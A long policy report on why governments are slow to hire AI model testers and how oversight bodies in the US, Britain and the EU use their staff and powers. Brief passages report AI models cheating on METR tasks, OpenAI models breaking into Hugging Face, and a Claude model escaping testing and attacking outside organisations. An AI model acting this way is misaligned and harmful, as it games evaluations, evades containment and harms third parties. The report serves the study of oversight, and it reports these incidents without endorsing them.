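The excepted service lets an agency avoid the competitive ranking described above. One part of it, Schedule A, covers jobs for which OPM considers the usual examination impractical. The *Hiring Process Job Aid* from Treasury's Administrative Resource Center shows that some Schedule A hires need no public announcement. In OPM's model, skipping the announcement, the application period and the ranking would save up to 28 days. The agency still has to find, interview and vet candidates, so the saving is usually smaller. The risk is that managers will hire people they already know.

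OPM allows direct hire within the competitive service for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need for staff. An agency must still advertise the job, but it can offer it to any qualified applicant without ranking them or applying veterans' preference. That might save about two weeks, but it doesn't speed up vetting, and it helps only if qualified people apply.

A shared certificate lets several agencies hire from one list of candidates who have already passed the tests. This can save each agency most of the work before the interview. It also gives small offices better screening than they could do themselves. OPM wants 60 percent of federal hiring to work this way, but its director, Scott Kupor, conceded in March 2026 that "we're nowhere near that today". Agencies can still ignore the list or interview everyone again.

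Personnel exchanges bring company employees into government for a limited time. It can get experienced people without persuading them to change careers, and companies get staff who understand government. OPM has signed up technology companies to nominate employees. Conflicts of interest make exchanges much less useful for an office that tests those companies' products.

None of these four routes removes the wait after the offer. A manager who used the fastest one but required a full Top Secret clearance would still wait about five months.

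### The Tech Force

The Trump administration's Tech Force is the largest recent test of whether the US government can hire engineers quickly. OPM announced it on 15 December 2025 and aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, mostly early in their careers and for two-year terms. According to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, OPM would test all the applicants and agencies would hire from its lists. The jobs were under Schedule A, so the programme combined two of the faster hiring routes, and it had strong support from the White House.

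| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Launch, with a target of 1,000 hires by the end of March |
| 2 February 2026 | Applications close |
| March | OPM sends agencies its first two lists |
| Mid-April | More than 700 candidates on three lists |
| 27 May | About 200 people selected, about 10 at work |
| June | About 60 at work |
| 17 November | About 500 at work |

Selection caused the first delay. Just under 10,000 people applied, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*, and OPM put them through a technical test, a résumé review and a screening interview. The first lists therefore reached agencies only a few weeks before all 1,000 people were due to be hired. Agencies then took until late May to select about 200 people from the more than 700 names they had received.

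By that time the larger problem was getting the people selected to start work. About 190 of the 200 had not started. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) quotes the director, Kevin Hennecken, as expecting more than 100 to be at work in June, but the number reached about 60. The housing department had just begun background checks on the people it had selected, after overhauling its hiring process. Its chief information officer liked the candidates and would have hired 50 to 100 if possible.

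WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026) reported that the first recruit started in May, at least three months after applications closed. OPM's ordinary 80-day model allows 60 days for this period. The comparison suggests that exemption from the usual ranking rules does not by itself make hiring fast, though it is somewhat harsh because a new programme with thousands of applicants needs time to set up.

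The autumn figures are better. Alder (2026), in *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, reports that "just about 500 engineers" were at work by 17 November, half the original goal of 1,000 and seven and a half months after the deadline. The programme had added nearly 90 people a month since June, and at that rate it would reach 1,000 around May 2027, more than a year late. An OPM spokesperson told Alder that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the programme would reach its goal.

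Officials have blamed different parts of the hiring process. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained about how long it takes to bring in a recruit after selection. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal programme for approving cloud services, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. The government temporarily put him on leave afterwards. If he was right, agencies hiring under Schedule A still had to follow some of the competitive service's rules.

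Even if the Tech Force reaches its target, it may add few people who can test frontier models. Its advertised work is mainly modernising agencies' computer systems, developing applications, organising data and introducing AI. The Institute for Law & AI argues that AI evaluation would fit the programme and might attract better applicants, but the listed projects did not include it. Agencies also have to pay the recruits from their own budgets, so CAISI could hire them only if it had money for the posts.

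The programme's exchange with companies is much smaller. In May about 15 managers were in the process of joining, and the first was due to start in June at the Office of Personnel Management. The managers take unpaid leave from their companies and can keep shares they have earned but do not yet fully own. The Justice Department's legal office approved this arrangement.

### Earlier programmes and the people who left

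The Tech Force has hired faster than its predecessors. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge brought in about 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, half as many as the Tech Force put to work in its first 11 months. Another programme for young technologists, the US Digital Corps, had 70 fellows in its last group. The comparison is a poor guide to quality, since the surge focused specifically on AI and many Tech Force recruits are general software or data engineers.

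The Presidential Management Fellows programme shows the risk of relying on shared lists. OPM chose promising graduates as finalists (825 in 2024), and agencies decided whether to hire them. In the ten years before the government closed the programme in 2025, an average of half the finalists never got a federal post. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this fee discouraged agencies from hiring, and that long waits probably led some finalists to take other jobs.

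OPM had therefore done the expensive work of finding and testing good people, but the government lost half of them at the last stage. The Tech Force has a similar structure. Its agencies had selected fewer than a third of the listed candidates by late May, though some were probably still interviewing.

Both programmes are small compared with the number of people who have left. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the government lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles, or 33 for every Tech Force recruit at work in November. If that figure counts only departures, and agencies replaced IT staff at the same rate as other employees (about one for every three who left), the net loss would still be around 11,000, more than 20 times the number of people the Tech Force had added.

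Many of those who left maintained old systems or ran help desks, and few would have known how to evaluate a frontier model. The government also closed 18F, a unit of technologists that helped other agencies, and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. Those teams had years of experience bringing engineers into government, which would have helped a new recruitment programme.

The cuts also made the workforce older, although the Tech Force was meant to make it younger. The share of federal employees under 30 fell from 8.9 percent in early 2025 to 7.9 percent in early 2026.

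### Britain and the European Union

Hiring for AI oversight can be slow in Europe too, though the clearest examples are individual appointments. Geoffrey Irving started at AISI about four months after he was recruited. Part of that time may have been his notice period with a previous employer, but it is still more than twice the American average of 46 days from accepting an offer to starting work.

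The EU's AI Office announced its lead scientific adviser about 20 months after applications closed. It has filled other jobs faster, and senior posts often take a long time to fill everywhere. But ordinary applicants also face a long wait, as those who answered the office's July 2026 call can expect posts to open during 2027. Even the first of them will probably have waited about half a year.

An office can grow despite a few slow appointments, as AISI did. AISI could hire for several jobs at once, so a four-month wait for one person did not delay the others.

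### Law, habit or a shortage of recruiters?

OPM's 80-day model includes the public notice, ranking and checks that the law requires. If agencies can meet those requirements in 80 days, they take 101 for some other reason. The requirements still account for part of the 80 days, since an agency without a special exemption has to advertise the job and rank applicants. Congress could remove those two steps, but that would shorten hiring by a month at most and remove much of the protection against patronage.

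The speed of some security clearances is even better evidence that the law is not the main obstacle. The Institute for Law & AI points out that political appointees have sometimes received clearances within weeks or days, when officials knew the matter was urgent. Officials had the same legal powers as in slower cases but gave these ones priority. The government cannot treat every recruit as urgent, though, because moving one person to the front of the queue delays everyone else in it.

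Habit accounts for some of the delay. In fiscal 2024, 26 percent of hiring managers did not know about the special hiring routes available to them. Agencies kept using self-rating questionnaires for years when better tests were available. Officials are also cautious by habit, which is understandable. An official who approves an interim clearance for a spy may lose their career, but is unlikely to be punished if a good engineer gives up waiting. OPM's *Hiring Process Analysis Tool* notes that agencies can miss a qualified candidate if they hurry and lose the best candidates if they take too long.

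A shortage of people to process applications also seems to slow hiring, most clearly in vetting. Between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, the backlog of investigations fell by 38 percent and the average high-risk investigation became 43 percent shorter, as one would expect if cases spend most of their time waiting in a queue. The ClearanceJobs figures also suggest this, since adjudicators took 126 days after investigators had finished. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which was rebuilding after staff cuts, had about 250 prospective employees waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

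It is harder to tell how much a lack of recruiters slows the steps before the offer, because agencies already complete those steps about on time. At that stage, agencies may instead lack the technical judgement to assess candidates. A bipartisan bill introduced in December 2025 would help federal hiring teams assess AI skills. *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026) describes a different remedy, which could reduce paperwork but would not by itself identify good evaluators.

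Political decisions caused the longest delay for some offices. President Trump froze most civilian hiring in January 2025 and extended the freeze until October, with exceptions for national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. Managers without an exemption could not begin the 80-day hiring process. In February 2025 the president also ordered a plan under which agencies would hire no more than one person for every four who left.

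An office that already has money and permission to hire would save the most time on vetting. Letting a recruit who needs Top Secret clearance start on a preliminary determination would save about 124 days and require no change in the law. Removing the job announcement and the ranking of applicants would save up to 28 days.

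## What happens when AI changes faster than agencies can hire

The length of the software tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold a year at the rate the non-profit METR measured in late 2026. A US agency can easily take a year to get a new specialist working, and much longer if it first has to ask Congress for the money. The specialist's skills will probably still be useful by then, but the tests the agency had planned may be too easy for the newest models.

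### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The law professor Gary Marchant defines the pacing problem as one where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). Marchant wrote in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that, as a result, some problems fall under increasingly outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

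American food law was out of date for decades. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, when most people thought such substances were rare. Scientists soon found that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the law, which it did not do until 1996.

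An agency can also have suitable rules but lack the people to apply them. The EU's AI Office, for example, already has its enforcement powers but will still be filling posts in 2027.

David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is fairly easy to steer while its effects are still unknown. By the time they are clear, businesses and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Faster institutions would solve the pacing problem but would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because even an agency that could hire in a day would have to guess which skills it would need.

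The dilemma sometimes gives regulators a good reason to wait. The American Academy of Actuaries calls this the "information problem": work on new rules is wasted if the technology soon fails, and premature rules may turn out too strict or too weak. But an agency learns nothing about AI while it waits for a recruit's background check. Delays in hiring testers may make the dilemma worse, because testing is one of the few ways to learn about a model's effects before many people depend on it.

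### How far AI moves during one hire

A simple model shows how much can change while an agency recruits. Let L be the time from recognising a need to having a working specialist, and d the time in which some measure of AI's abilities doubles. Over the time L, the measure grows by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

The best-known measure is METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. Leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's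 Worth of Human Work*. If L is 12 months:

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

If the trend continued, the leading models' time horizon would grow from one working week to about ten while the agency was getting its specialist in place.

The table repeats the calculation for other delays and for two slower growth rates that METR estimated earlier. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days for the period since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's estimate for models released since 2023 was about 129 days.

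| Delay (L) | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 129 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 days, the average federal hire | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 217 days, a hire who waits for full Top Secret clearance | 3.9 times | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 7 times | 3.6 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 50 times | 13 times |

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

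The measure covers only part of what AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results a computer can check. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. A 50 percent success rate is also too low for many purposes. Metavert lists a time horizon of about 17 hours at that rate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but about 3 hours at 80 percent.

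Progress on companies' own work may be much slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's internal data on research tasks. The extrapolation for September 2026 gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. A gap that large probably reflects different kinds of work as well as different abilities. The growth rate matters more for hiring, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that slower rate is typical of real work, a year's delay in hiring sets an agency back less than the table suggests.

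A model that can do tasks ten times longer is also not ten times as dangerous, and it doesn't require ten times as many testers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. For AI models, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

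METR's experience shows that tests become outdated as the time horizon grows. In January 2026 it increased its number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On 8 May, about one doubling time later, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long. It also had no results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it gives limited capacity as a general reason for such gaps. METR had these problems even though it does not have to follow federal hiring rules, so faster hiring alone would not keep a government's tests up to date.

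New tests also become more expensive as the tasks get longer. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks. If three people each spend 40 hours on one task, METR pays for 120 hours of work before testing any model on it.

### How many people must join each year

An office also has to replace the people who leave. Once its size is steady:

headcount = hires per year × average years served

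The largest version of the CAISI+ proposal has 150 technical staff. If they all served two-year "tours of duty", as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has suggested for CAISI, the office would need to hire 75 people a year, or about three every two weeks.

Federal hiring takes 101 days on average, so an office hiring 75 people a year would have about 21 hires in progress at any time (75 × 101/365). If every recruit waited for a full Top Secret clearance, it would have about 45. The office would therefore need several recruiters who understood the work, or its testers would spend much of their time interviewing.

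Two-year terms also mean that half the staff would have been there for less than a year. If people needed six months to learn the work, a quarter of the 150 would be learning at any time, and only about 112 would be fully productive.

None of the three oversight bodies seems to have hired technical staff at this pace. AISI grew from nothing in 2023 to about 90 technical staff in August 2025, a net gain of roughly 45 a year. It hired more people than that, because it also replaced staff who left, but it has not published how many did. The AI Office hired 27 technology specialists in 2024. CAISI had no openings at the end of September 2026.

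The US government as a whole can hire many more engineers than this. The Tech Force put about 500 people to work in its first 11 months. An office that needed 75 a year would take about one in seven of these hires, though few of them may be AI specialists.

Keeping people longer may be easier than recruiting more. With an average stay of three years, the 150-person office would need 50 hires a year instead of 75.

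### The budget calendar

A federal agency that wants new posts usually starts by asking for the money. Agencies normally begin preparing their requests in the spring, about 18 months before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. They send the requests to the White House budget office around September and get its decisions in late autumn. The president's budget is due in Congress on the first Monday of February. Congress then has about eight months to pass the appropriations, but it usually misses the deadline.

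On that schedule, work on the fiscal 2027 budget began around April 2025, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Officials had to estimate how many testers the government would need for models that nobody had built yet. Over 18 months, the time horizon grows about 32-fold at METR's latest rate and about 7-fold at its long-run rate.

When Congress misses the deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law. Such laws generally continue funding at the previous year's rate and bar agencies from starting activities that Congress did not fund that year. Under such a law, CAISI can keep paying its current staff, but it can't count on money for the 34 extra posts in the administration's request, so it would be risky to promise those jobs to anyone.

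The current stopgap law expires on 11 December 2026, ten weeks into the fiscal year. If Congress funded the full request that day and CAISI then hired at the average federal speed, the first recruit would start in late March 2027, nearly two years after work on the budget began. That matches the bottom row of the table. The delay could be longer, because some stopgap laws since 2010 have lasted almost six months.

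Agencies can use some of this waiting time to prepare for hiring. The AI Office already collects applications for posts that depend on future budgets, and a US agency could write job descriptions and technical tests before its funding arrives.

Congress can also move much faster when it wants to. It can write an exception for one office into a stopgap law, or pass emergency spending, as it did within weeks during the Covid pandemic. CAISI's needs are tiny by comparison, so the two-year wait is mainly due to low priority.

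### Testing models within 30 days

A June 2026 executive order gives some idea of the staff a government needs to test AI models before release. According to the Federation of American Scientists, national security agencies set a classified test of hacking ability, and a model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access up to 30 days before the model goes to its first outside users, a group of "trusted partners". Participation is voluntary.

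Outsiders can't easily check whether the agencies have enough people for this. The White House completed the testing framework in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many other details of the process are confidential. Published figures allow only a rough estimate.

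METR's page names 12 American models from roughly the six months to May 2026, or about 24 a year. Some of them would probably fall below the classified threshold, so a range of 12 to 24 covered models a year seems reasonable. At the upper end, with 30 days for each:

24 × 30/365 ≈ 2 models in testing at a time

This is an average, and companies don't space their releases evenly. If release dates were random, the agencies would have at least three models to test at once about a third of the time, and at least four about one day in seven.

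METR's methods give an idea of the work for each model. One time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and several human reviewers, and typically takes at least one to two weeks. Suppose that such an evaluation occupies four people for two weeks, and that a full assessment needs five of them, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, the hijacking of AI agents, general abilities and safeguards:

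5 evaluations × 4 people × 2 weeks = 40 person-weeks per model

A 30-day window contains about four working weeks, so each model would need ten people full time. Two models at once would need 20 people, and four would need 40. Over a year, 24 models would take 960 person-weeks, or about 22 people working 44 weeks each.

CAISI's budget supports an estimated 18 to 27 technical staff. That is barely enough for the average load, and only if CAISI stopped writing standards, researching new methods and evaluating Chinese models. It could not handle four models at once, though AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, probably could.

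With 12 models a year, the work would occupy about 11 people, and all the staff figures would double if each evaluation took twice as long. The order's classified test covers only hacking and, on the same assumptions, would take four or five people a year. The National Security Agency, whose director decides which models meet the threshold, can presumably spare that many. So 30 days may be enough for the order's narrow purpose, even though CAISI has too few people for a broader assessment of every model.

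Extra staff would help less if the window were shorter. The order allows access for up to 30 days, and a developer might offer only ten. METR needs time to set up access to a new model, repair tasks that break and check suspicious results, and many of these steps must be done in order. Studies of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would probably take more than 30 days. An agency also can't wait until a model arrives to start recruiting, because the average federal hire takes more than three times as long as the full 30 days.

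### Lasting skills and AI tools

A specialist's knowledge goes out of date more slowly than the models do. Fithian's study of METR's data on 26 AI models used item-response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed decades ago for exams and aptitude tests. This method produced better estimates of the models' time horizons than METR's own. METR has replaced many of the tasks since March 2025 but kept the same basic approach. Someone who could design experiments and analyse the results in 2025 could therefore still do useful work at the end of 2026.

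Knowledge of how particular models behave goes out of date faster. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Metavert reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. To recognise such behaviour, testers need recent experience of working with new models. An agency would do better to recruit people with strong general skills and let them learn on the job than to look for experts on the current models, who may start work after the next ones come out.

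AI tools could let each tester do more. METR already uses AI models to flag possible cheating, and CAISI has built a similar tool. ErnestScribbler used AI to write practically all the code for the check of METR's trend. AI models are best at well-specified work such as writing test software, so an office with few programmers can now build much more than it could a few years ago.

Faster test runs would shorten a two-week evaluation only slightly, however, because METR's 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day. Using AI to repair broken tasks and sort through the results would save more time, but METR still has several people check the runs that its software flags.

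AI is less useful for deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations as part of its November update, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. If AI tools halved the work per model, 24 models a year would require 11 people instead of 22, but those 11 would need the judgement that is hardest to recruit. An office would also have to be careful about using a company's model to check the same company's next one, because the two could share weaknesses.

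### Reserves, careful hiring and slower AI

Reservists and borrowed staff could help with the busiest periods. On the assumptions above, an office with 20 permanent testers could handle two models at once. It would have three or more models to test about a third of the time, or roughly 120 days a year. That is just within the 130-day limit in the proposal for a Pentagon reserve. The reservists would need clearances and training in advance. Conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the best candidates, but would probably leave some from universities and national laboratories.

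Federally funded research centres are a more practical source of extra staff, because their people already work for the government and many have security clearances. Besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Federation of American Scientists names MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which have all worked on AI and cybersecurity.

Governments can also share the work, as CAISI and AISI did when they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together.

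Weakening the rules against patronage would save agencies little time, at most 28 days. Over that period, AI's time horizon grows by about 20 percent at METR's latest rate. Letting recruits who need a Top Secret clearance start after preliminary vetting would save more time than the horizon takes to double, and having money ready for new posts could save more than a year. Open competition is also especially valuable in an office whose findings can embarrass companies or ministers, because a politically chosen tester may be reluctant to report bad news.

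Preliminary vetting is also risky, because a spy who passed it could do a great deal of damage with access to an unreleased model. New recruits should probably work only on public models until they pass the full check.

Slower AI development would also narrow the gap. The growth factor depends only on the ratio of L to d, so doubling d has the same effect as halving L. If the time horizon doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, it would grow about threefold during a 12-month delay instead of tenfold. An agreement between governments or companies to limit AI development could therefore help an oversight body as much as a very large improvement in hiring.

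Such an agreement would be hard to reach, because governments have rarely held back a technology with great commercial or military value. It would also need inspectors to check that companies kept to the limits. The inspectors would need many of the same skills as model testers, so demand for specialists might rise at first.

AI development may be speeding up instead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic in which METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's growing role in AI research. The 3.6-month doubling time may already include some of this acceleration, but if it fell to 2.5 months, the time horizon would grow about 28-fold during a 12-month delay.

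## Whether expert staff can affect decisions

Even if an oversight body hires good testers in time, decision-makers may not act on their results. In June 2026 the US government forced two leading AI models offline, and its testers appear to have had little say in the decision.

Expertise, formal authority and influence are separate. Expertise is the ability to find out what a model can do. Formal authority is a legal power to make a company or another official do something. Influence is harder to define, but a reasonable test is whether different findings from the experts would have changed a decision.

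A person or agency can have technical expertise, legal authority or influence without having the other two. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer, but they can't compel anyone and seem to have had little influence in June. The Commerce Department had the authority to block the models and could have used it without running any tests. Several business leaders influenced the decision because the president listens to them, although they had no legal power over exports and probably no test results of their own.

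Outsiders often misjudge how much influence an office has. They may see it as influential when it only tells ministers what they already believe, or as idle when its private warnings have stopped a bad decision early.

| Body | Technical staff | Legal power over developers | Ties to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Perhaps two dozen | None | Weak in June 2026; senior staff since asked to report to the White House |
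| AISI | More than 100 | None | Close links to the prime minister and intelligence agencies |
| AI Office | Most of a safety unit of just over 40 | Can demand information and access, order changes and impose fines | Part of the European Commission, which takes the decisions |

### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order on testing frontier models before release. It made the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responsible for a classified test of the models' hacking ability, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, which had orders to stop publishing its findings.

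On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president. They included former White House AI chief David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence than they did. Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions, none of whom worked at CAISI. Among the seven were Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in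 charge of export controls.

Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, argued for demands friendlier to industry. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew them. The dates of the withdrawal and return come from Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

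Transformer bases its judgement that CAISI's results counted for little mainly on who took part in these discussions. That is some evidence, but Lutnick or Kessler could have passed the results on, since CAISI belongs to their department. CAISI may also have mattered more to the models' return than to their withdrawal, because Fall's technical meetings came between the two.

Nobody outside the government can check this, because CAISI has not published what it found. If its tests revealed a serious new danger, the government needs to explain why the models could return within three weeks. One possible explanation is that Anthropic improved the models' safeguards. If the tests revealed none, the government needs to explain why it blocked the models.

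CAISI also had only a minor role when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. Under such a system, a company has to satisfy whoever has the president's attention, and good test results may not be enough.

### Pressure on CAISI's independence

The White House had intervened in CAISI before the export controls. In April it removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because the administration was hostile towards Anthropic, his former employer. Around the same time, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to help manage CAISI, according to a Commerce official cited by Reuters. In May the Commerce Department deleted a description of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft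 from its website without explanation.

Fall, who succeeded Burns, resigned in July after about three months. Burns's removal is much clearer evidence of political pressure, because a resignation can have many causes. But together the two departures left CAISI without a full-time leader, because its acting director also runs NIST.

A senator from the president's own party objected to the halt to publications. Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and did not argue against classified testing. Congress was still asking about the halt in August, according to ABC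 News.

Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, and the NSA's tests may draw on software flaws that only the agency knows about. But CAISI could withhold the methods and still publish overall scores, much as it did in its reports on Chinese models. Publication also gives testers some protection, because officials can more easily ignore or misquote a finding that nobody else has seen.

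The halt was partial, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 still came out in July. That left a larger gap in public knowledge about American models, which many more American businesses and agencies use.

### Reporting to the White House

The three senior CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to The Information. This is probably the informal reporting line that two former officials described to the Associated Press in November (carried by ABC News).

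The June episode is the best argument for the move. If people in the White House decide what happens to a model, testers who report to the White House are more likely to be heard before the decision. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer. Supporters also think the move would make CAISI more prominent and might bring it more money. Congress sets CAISI's budget, but the White House could ask for more than it did for 2027.

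Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should be making policy. The fear is plausible, because the White House removed Burns and stopped CAISI's reports. It also has a stake in the results, because in September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without saying how the government would check on them. If CAISI found that a company had broken the pact, that could embarrass the president as well as the company.

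The informal arrangement adds to the problem because outsiders can't easily tell who gave CAISI an instruction. It may not improve coordination much, because CAISI's senior staff could end up answering to Kratsios, Cairncross and the head of NIST, while Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, coordinates AI policy across the government.

The move would probably give CAISI more influence and less independence. The loss of independence would be easier to accept if CAISI could publish again, because outsiders could then compare its findings with the White House's decisions.

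### AISI's influence in Britain

AISI has no legal powers over developers either, but Transformer reports that it has more influence across its own government. Its work feeds into British regulation, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend the country's networks. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has served as the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director until August 2026 came from GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the cyber centre. AISI's testers can therefore take alarming findings to people who are able to act on them.

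The evidence that AISI changes what companies do is stronger than the evidence that it changes government policy. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 before releasing the model. Transformer describes AISI's contacts in government but gives no example of a ministerial decision that AISI changed.

Personal ties can also disappear quickly. Britain got a new prime minister in July 2026, and an adviser one leader trusts may matter less to the next. The risk would be greater in the United States, where each new president replaces thousands of officials. This is one reason the British approach might not work as well for CAISI.

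AISI's influence in London also gives it little power over decisions in the United States. AISI did not prevent the 17-day loss of access to American models in the autumn, or Anthropic's decision to release Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office can require companies to cooperate. By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers took effect, it had publicly used only the mildest of them, the formal request for information. It sent the first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could alert it to problems that companies do not report.

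Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the office's first questions. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

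According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, these requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking to it. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October.

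The office asked for details of every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether it affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel had held a special meeting on 9 October about such incidents and self-improving AI (the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*).

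In this case, specialists helped decide what to ask, and the companies had a legal duty to answer. CAISI or AISI could have asked the same questions, but a company could have refused to answer. The AI Office still has to judge the answers, which is a lot of work for a safety unit of its size. It has some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by September was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

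The stronger powers take longer to use. If a company ignores a request, the office can send another, after which the company risks a fine. It also risks a fine if its answer is false or incomplete. Before the office orders changes to a model, it usually holds talks in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, which often end with a company promising to change its behaviour.

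In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but it has not come close to doing so. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

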